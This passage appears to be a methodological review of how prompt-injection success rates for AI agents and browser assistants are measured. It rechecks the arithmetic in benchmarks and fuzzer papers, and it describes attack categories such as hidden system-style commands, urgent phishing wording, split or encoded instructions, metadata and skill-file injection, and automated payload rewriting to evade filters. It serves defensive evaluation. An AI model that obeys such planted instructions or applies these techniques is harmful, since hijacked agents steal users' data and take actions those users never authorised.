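The main drawback is that the search results no longer count towards the scores. Nie and colleagues simulated a version that uses half the tests to guide the search and the other half to estimate the rates. The estimates were unbiased, but in short runs their mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than that of the ordinary biased average. The higher error is usually worth accepting when comparing categories, because the bias affects some categories much more than others.

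A tester with 1,600 tests and four techniques could use 200 tests to search each technique and another 200 to measure its success rate. The 200 measurement tests per technique are enough to tell a 10% success rate from a 20% one in a single comparison, as long as they use many different payloads.

### INFUSE as a planned comparison

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, show what the measurement stage can look like. Their benchmark has 40 tasks for agents that work through a command line, and 56 fixed attacks in five categories:

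- stealing data (11 attacks)
- changing data without permission (13)
- gaining extra privileges (12)
- damaging the system or disabling its safeguards (10)
- introducing malicious software packages (10)

The researchers wrote the attacks by hand instead of searching for them, and early results didn't affect which attacks ran later. They also ran the tasks without an attack to tell a hijack from an ordinary failure. Across 19 models, the average attack success rate was 19.6% according to a language model judge and 15.4% according to automatic checks for evidence such as stolen files.

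*INFUSE* charts its results by attack category and gives exact rates by model and by task. Attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time when the agent was writing technical documentation, 49.9% when it was organising files and 4.6% when it was processing images. A category tested mostly on the first two tasks could therefore look far more dangerous than one tested mostly on the third.

The study has 26,220 runs without defences, out of the 42,560 that a full grid would contain (40 tasks × 56 attacks × 19 models). Some tasks offer nowhere to plant certain attacks, and the number of runs per model ranges from 94 for one Gemini model to 1,977 for one Gemma model. A fair comparison would use only the tasks and models that all five categories share, or give each combination of task and model equal weight.

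Equal numbers of runs don't guarantee equal exposure to attacks. The attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so the researchers warn against reading the low rate as resistance.

Selection also affects a later experiment, in which the researchers took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had already produced a hijack and replayed them in two other agent programs, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% produced a hijack again. The researchers attribute the drop to the change of program, but some of the attacks would have failed on a second try in the original program too. Replaying the same combinations there would show how much of the drop comes from selection.

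### What frozen payloads can't measure

*INFUSE* doesn't study attackers who adapt to the target model, apart from one use of GCG on open models. Any set of frozen payloads has the same limit, even if a good search produced it. Its scores measure how well those payloads work, and a longer search might find better ones. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

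Frozen payloads can also be a poor test of a different model. AgentVigil's payloads did worse on Claude than handwritten attacks did. In Dziemian and colleagues' retest, none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Testers therefore need to run the search against the agent they want to measure, and repeat it for each new version.

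A tester can estimate the effect of a longer search by saving the payloads at several points in the search and measuring each set on the same held-out tasks. In an invented example, split instructions succeed on 8% of those tasks after 100 search tests, 12% after 200 and 16% after 400, while urgent wording stays at 18% throughout. Urgent wording is stronger at all three points, but split instructions are still improving and could overtake it, so a developer shouldn't assume that 16% is the highest rate they can reach.

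## Checking a published category table

Readers can check many published success rates with simple arithmetic, even when the paper leaves out some of the data. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) describes a fuzzer for AI browsers, which are web browsers with a built-in agent, and breaks down its successes by attack category. The paper is good practice because it contains enough numbers to check and other writers have repeated its main figure.

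### How the fuzzer works

The fuzzer runs inside a real browser. For each test, it builds a web page with a link or button, often invisible, and a planted instruction to click it. It then opens the page in a new tab and has the agent process it, for example by summarising it. If the agent clicks the link or button, a script records a success. Each test lasts at most 30 seconds.

The payloads come from 248 templates in 12 categories. In about 30% of tests, the fuzzer picks a template at random and uses it unchanged. In the rest, it picks one according to a weight, and a language model called the generator rewrites it in the light of the last five results. The weight is:

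weight = base weight × e^(2 × success rate so far)

A template that succeeded in its only test has about 7.4 times the weight of one that has never succeeded. A rule like this can bias category scores (see the previous section), but the effect is probably small in a campaign of 100 tests. If the base weights are equal, the successful template is one of 248 and has only a 3% chance of being picked each time. The number of tests in a category probably depends more on how many templates it contains.

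Cohen reports 100 tests with each of three generators against a simplified browser assistant built in-house. The paper calls these results "illustrative" in some places and "preliminary" in others, so it is unclear how much of the data comes from real tests. The checks below assume the counts are real.

### Shares of 28 successes

The three generators produced 28 successes between them. Cohen divides these into five categories and concludes that urgent social engineering combined with hidden system-style commands works best against current agents.

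| Category | Published share | Nearest number out of 28 | Share that number would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email phishing with urgent wording | 42% | 12 | 43% |
| System-style commands hidden in comments | 23% | 6 | 21% |
| Instructions split across the page | 18% | 5 | 18% |
| Encoded text | 12% | 3 | 11% |
| Instructions in page metadata | 5% | 1 | 4% |

The published percentages add up to 100% because they are shares of the successes, not success rates.

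Four of the five also don't match any whole number of attacks out of 28. The smallest total that could produce all five is 57, with counts of 24, 13, 10, 7 and 3. Perhaps these are counts of labels, with about two per successful payload, but the chart's caption gives the total as 28 attacks.

Turning the shares into success rates requires the number of tests in each category, which Cohen doesn't report. Another chart covers "attack technique effectiveness by type", but its caption has no test counts either. If the fuzzer had divided its 300 tests evenly, each category would have had 25, and twelve phishing successes would be a success rate of 48%. But if 150 of the tests used phishing and ten used metadata, the rates would be 8% for phishing and 10% for metadata, the category with the smallest share.

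Even if the tests were split evenly, one generator's results would be too few to judge a category by. A technique that works 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing in all eight tests.

The categories also change within the paper. The templates have 12, the results have five, and a later discussion of attack types has seven. Hidden comments and page metadata are separate categories in the results, but the later list puts both under "structural injection". Three types in that list have no row in the results: instructions in the page's address, instructions that appear after a delay, and pages so long that they crowd out the agent's original instructions. The fuzzer may never have tried them, they may all have failed, or Cohen may have counted them under other headings.

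Some payloads fit several categories. The paper's example of a phishing template combines urgent wording, a fake system command in a hidden comment, and further instructions in the page's address. If an agent clicks the link on that page, nobody can tell which of these caused the click. The success would count towards phishing because that is the template's label.

### Comparing the three generators

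| Generator | Successes in 100 tests | First success | Running total at five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | Test 23 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | Test 18 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 |
| Unnamed "advanced" model | 15 | Test 7 | 1, 4, 8, 12, 15 |

Cohen suggests a chi-square test to check whether the generators differ. The test measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if all three were equally good. Cohen writes that for this example the test "could yield" a result of 8.47, with a p-value below 0.05.

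The paper's formula uses only the successes. With 28 successes and three generators, the expected number for each is 9.33:

(5 − 9.33)² ÷ 9.33 + (8 − 9.33)² ÷ 9.33 + (15 − 9.33)² ÷ 9.33 = 5.64

For three groups, the p-value is e^(−χ²/2), where χ² is the chi-square result. Here it is about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A standard test also counts the failures (95, 92 and 85), which raises χ² to 6.22 and lowers the p-value to about 0.04.

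The correct p-value is therefore just below 0.05, but it doesn't show which generators differ. The largest gap, between 15 successes and 5, has a p-value of 0.018 on its own and 0.055 after Holm's correction for three comparisons. Each generator learns from its earlier results, so the fuzzing tests aren't independent and even these p-values are probably too low.

The comparison of first successes is even weaker. Cohen describes the advanced model as 3.3 times faster than Llama 3.1 because it first succeeded at test 7 and Llama 3.1 at test 23. Each number comes from a single campaign. A generator with a true success rate of 5% has a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in its first seven tests, and one with a rate of 15% has a 32% chance of failing all seven. The order could easily reverse in a second campaign.

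The running totals also seem to contradict the first-success figures. Five totals from a campaign of 100 tests were probably taken at tests 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If so, Llama 3.1 had one success by test 20, but its first success is reported at test 23. All three generators would also have been tied at test 20, with one success each. Ten of the 28 successes would have come in the last 20 tests, but the paper describes early discoveries followed by diminishing returns.

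Cohen also reports that payloads rewritten by the advanced model had a success rate 47% higher than unchanged templates. Under the fuzzer's settings, about 70 of that model's 100 tests used rewritten payloads and 30 used unchanged ones. If 11 of the 15 successes came from rewritten payloads, the improvement would be 18%, and if 12 did, it would be 71%. Because one success changes the result this much, the 47% figure is of very little use to a developer.

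The caption of another chart attributes 70% to 85% of successes to rewriting. But about 70% of the tests used rewritten payloads, so those tests would account for about 70% of the successes even if rewriting made no difference.

Running more campaigns would not have taken long. One test took between 10.5 and 12.9 seconds in the paper's timings, depending on the generator. At that rate, ten campaigns with each of the three generators would have taken less than ten hours on one machine.

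### The 58–74% failure rate

The paper's best-known claim, which also appears in the abstract, is that AI browsers and assistants block simple attacks but fail 58% to 74% of the time by the fuzzer's tenth iteration. The range comes from a table of six unnamed products, two browsers and four extensions. The table's caption calls it an "illustrative progressive evasion model showing projected success rates", so the figures are not results from tests of real products.

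The projections don't match the paper's own formula either. It describes how an attacker's chance of getting past a defence grows with each iteration:

chance of evasion = 1 − e^(−0.23 × iteration) × strength of the defence

A defence that blocks every simple attack has a strength of 1.

| Iteration | Range in the table | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0–8% | 50% |
| 5 | 19–31% | 68% |
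| 10 | 58–74% | 90% |

A weaker defence would make the formula's results even higher, so no defence strength can bring the result for the tenth iteration down to 74%. Cohen describes the 0.23 as an empirical value but doesn't show the data behind it.

Even if the figures were measurements, readers would need to know what counted as a trial. If 58% is the chance that at least one of ten attempts works, a single attempt has only about an 8% chance of working.

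The only target the paper describes in detail is the in-house assistant, which reads the text of a page and can click links and scroll. Cohen warns that results from this assistant don't reflect the security of any particular product. Elsewhere the paper treats the projections as findings. It states that the fuzzer learns to get around commercial filters within three to five iterations, and that mainstream tools pose an immediate risk to millions of users. It also reports that the fuzzer could manipulate 67% of navigation assistants, without giving the number of assistants.

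### How a projection became a finding

Seraphic's *How To Uncover Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities with In-Browser AI Fuzzer* presents the 58–74% under "Key Findings". Seraphic is a browser security company, now part of CrowdStrike, and Cohen is its co-founder and chief technology officer. The post also gives attack success rates of 73% for page summaries and 71% for answering questions about a page. The paper's table of features has no such percentages, only ratings from "Low" to "Very High" based on an analysis of what could go wrong. A quoted figure may come from a different version of a paper, so a reader should check earlier and later versions before deciding where it came from.

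Academic writers have repeated the claim too. A reading list from Ohio State University's natural language processing group gives the 58–74% range as a reported result. *AI, Fill This Form*, a 2026 workshop paper on AI browser extensions by dos Santos, Terada and colleagues, cites it as evidence that even the best deployed defences fail in most cases by the tenth iteration.

Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, cites Cohen's paper and one other for the claim that prompt injection still works after several rounds of mitigation. The ten iterations in Cohen's paper can't support that claim, because they are rounds of attack against an unchanged defence. Cohen's paper does contain one relevant anecdote. After a new rule made the assistant ignore commands in brackets, the fuzzer found a way to phrase them without brackets. This is only one round of mitigation, on a very simple agent.

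Promptfoo is more careful in its catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, where it marks the claims as "Paper-reported" and notes that independent reproduction is not documented.

These sources all trace back to one table, so repeating the figure adds no evidence for it. Prompt injection may well defeat most AI browsers within ten attempts, but confirming that would require measurement.

### What holds up

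The fuzzer's design is sound. It runs each test in a real browser, which keeps the scripts, styling and hidden elements that would be lost if the page's text were pasted into a prompt. Each test also gets its own tab, which makes one page less likely to affect the next.

The click is also a good oracle for this kind of attack because it is an action, so detecting it doesn't depend on a judge's reading of the agent's reply. Cohen reports no false positives. If that means all 28 successes were confirmed, up to 10% of successes could still be false in a longer campaign. Pages with the same link but no planted instruction would show how often the agent clicks anyway.

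The oracle misses attacks that work without a click, such as one that makes the agent add a false warning to its summary. Cohen acknowledges this and proposes comparing the agent's output with a list of known violations.

The paper also correctly defines a technique's effectiveness as the fraction of payloads using it that succeed. This is the category score from the first section, with one test per payload. The fuzzer's log stores the result and template of each test, and every template has a category, so a tester could compute a first version of the scores by grouping the log by category. They would still need to check the labels on rewritten payloads, because the generator may have changed the technique.

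A proper measurement would also be feasible. Running a finished payload and checking for a click takes about 8.3 seconds, so 200 tests for each of the 12 categories would take about five and a half hours.

### Tables that pass the same checks

The category table in the paper by dos Santos and colleagues is much easier to check. They tested whether an agent would fill in hidden form fields with its user's personal data. They built 100 pages, 20 for each type of data, and ran each page once with three Claude models in Anthropic's Chrome extension. The table shows how often the agent gave away all the requested data. These aren't hijack rates, because the pages contained no planted instructions, but the same arithmetic applies.

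| Type of data | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity details | 25% | 45% | 95% |
| Details about work | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| Location | 40% | 45% | 80% |
| Infrastructure secrets, such as keys | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Cryptocurrency and other Web3 assets | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| All pages | 19% | 27% | 64% |

Each row covers 20 pages, so every rate should be a multiple of 5%, and they all are. Because the rows are the same size, their plain average should equal the overall rate, and it does for all three models. Each type of data also appeared equally often on each kind of site, such as news or government pages, so the differences between rows don't come from the kinds of site.

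The conclusions also go further than the known denominator supports. Dos Santos and colleagues describe the more advanced models as completely blocking requests for secrets, but zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. At the other end of the table, 19 of 20 gives a Wilson interval of 76% to 99%.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) includes counts that allow similar checks. Saban wrote injection attacks by hand, based on descriptions in earlier papers, and tested them on browser agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The paper reports no successes in 140 runs and a two-sided upper limit of 2.60% on the success rate, which matches the value calculated from the count, 1 − 0.025^(1/140).

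The count of 140 seems slightly too high. The relevant experiments had 158 runs, and Saban excluded 18 because a bank balance used in one task had changed partway through. In one experiment, though, only 48 of the 54 runs included an attack, and the exclusion seems to remove just two of the other six, which would leave four runs without an attack among the 140. Without those four, the limit rises to 2.68%, which is not an important change. Excluding the 18 runs matters slightly more, because they included the only two recorded successes.

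A reader can sometimes work out a missing row from the published counts. Saban also tested coding agents by planting instructions in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. Against Sonnet 4.6, the best of three methods worked in 40 of 40 tests, and all three together worked in 40 of 120. The other two methods must therefore have failed in all 80 of their tests, so the 33% average combines success rates of 100%, 0% and 0%.

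Saban also reviewed six earlier papers on attacks against agents. By Saban's count, four of them tested models that were no longer available and did not release the exact attack text. Nobody can repeat those tests exactly, so a reader has to rely on the published numbers. Saban's result of zero doesn't show whether the original attacks would still work, because handwritten versions may be weaker than payloads from an automated search.

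### A checklist for category tables

The first two questions usually take only a few minutes, and a bad answer to either can make the rest unnecessary.

| Question | Fault it would have caught in the browser fuzzer paper |
|---|---|
| Did someone measure the figures? Search the text and captions for words such as "illustrative" and "projected". | The 58–74% failure rate is a projection. |
| Which agent and model version did the tester use? | The target was an in-house assistant, and the products in the projection have no names. |
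| Is each percentage a success rate or a share of successes? | The 42% for phishing is a share. |
| How many tests did each category get, and how did the fuzzer choose them? | The paper has no test counts by category, and its selection rule favours past successes. |
| Do the percentages match the counts? | Four of the five match no whole number out of 28. |
| Are the categories the same throughout, with a rule for payloads that fit several? | The paper has 12, five and seven categories, and its example payload fits at least two. |
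| Do the statistics come out the same when recalculated? | The chi-square result should be 6.22, not 8.47. |
| How many separate campaigns support each comparison? | The "3.3 times faster" claim compares one campaign with one other. |
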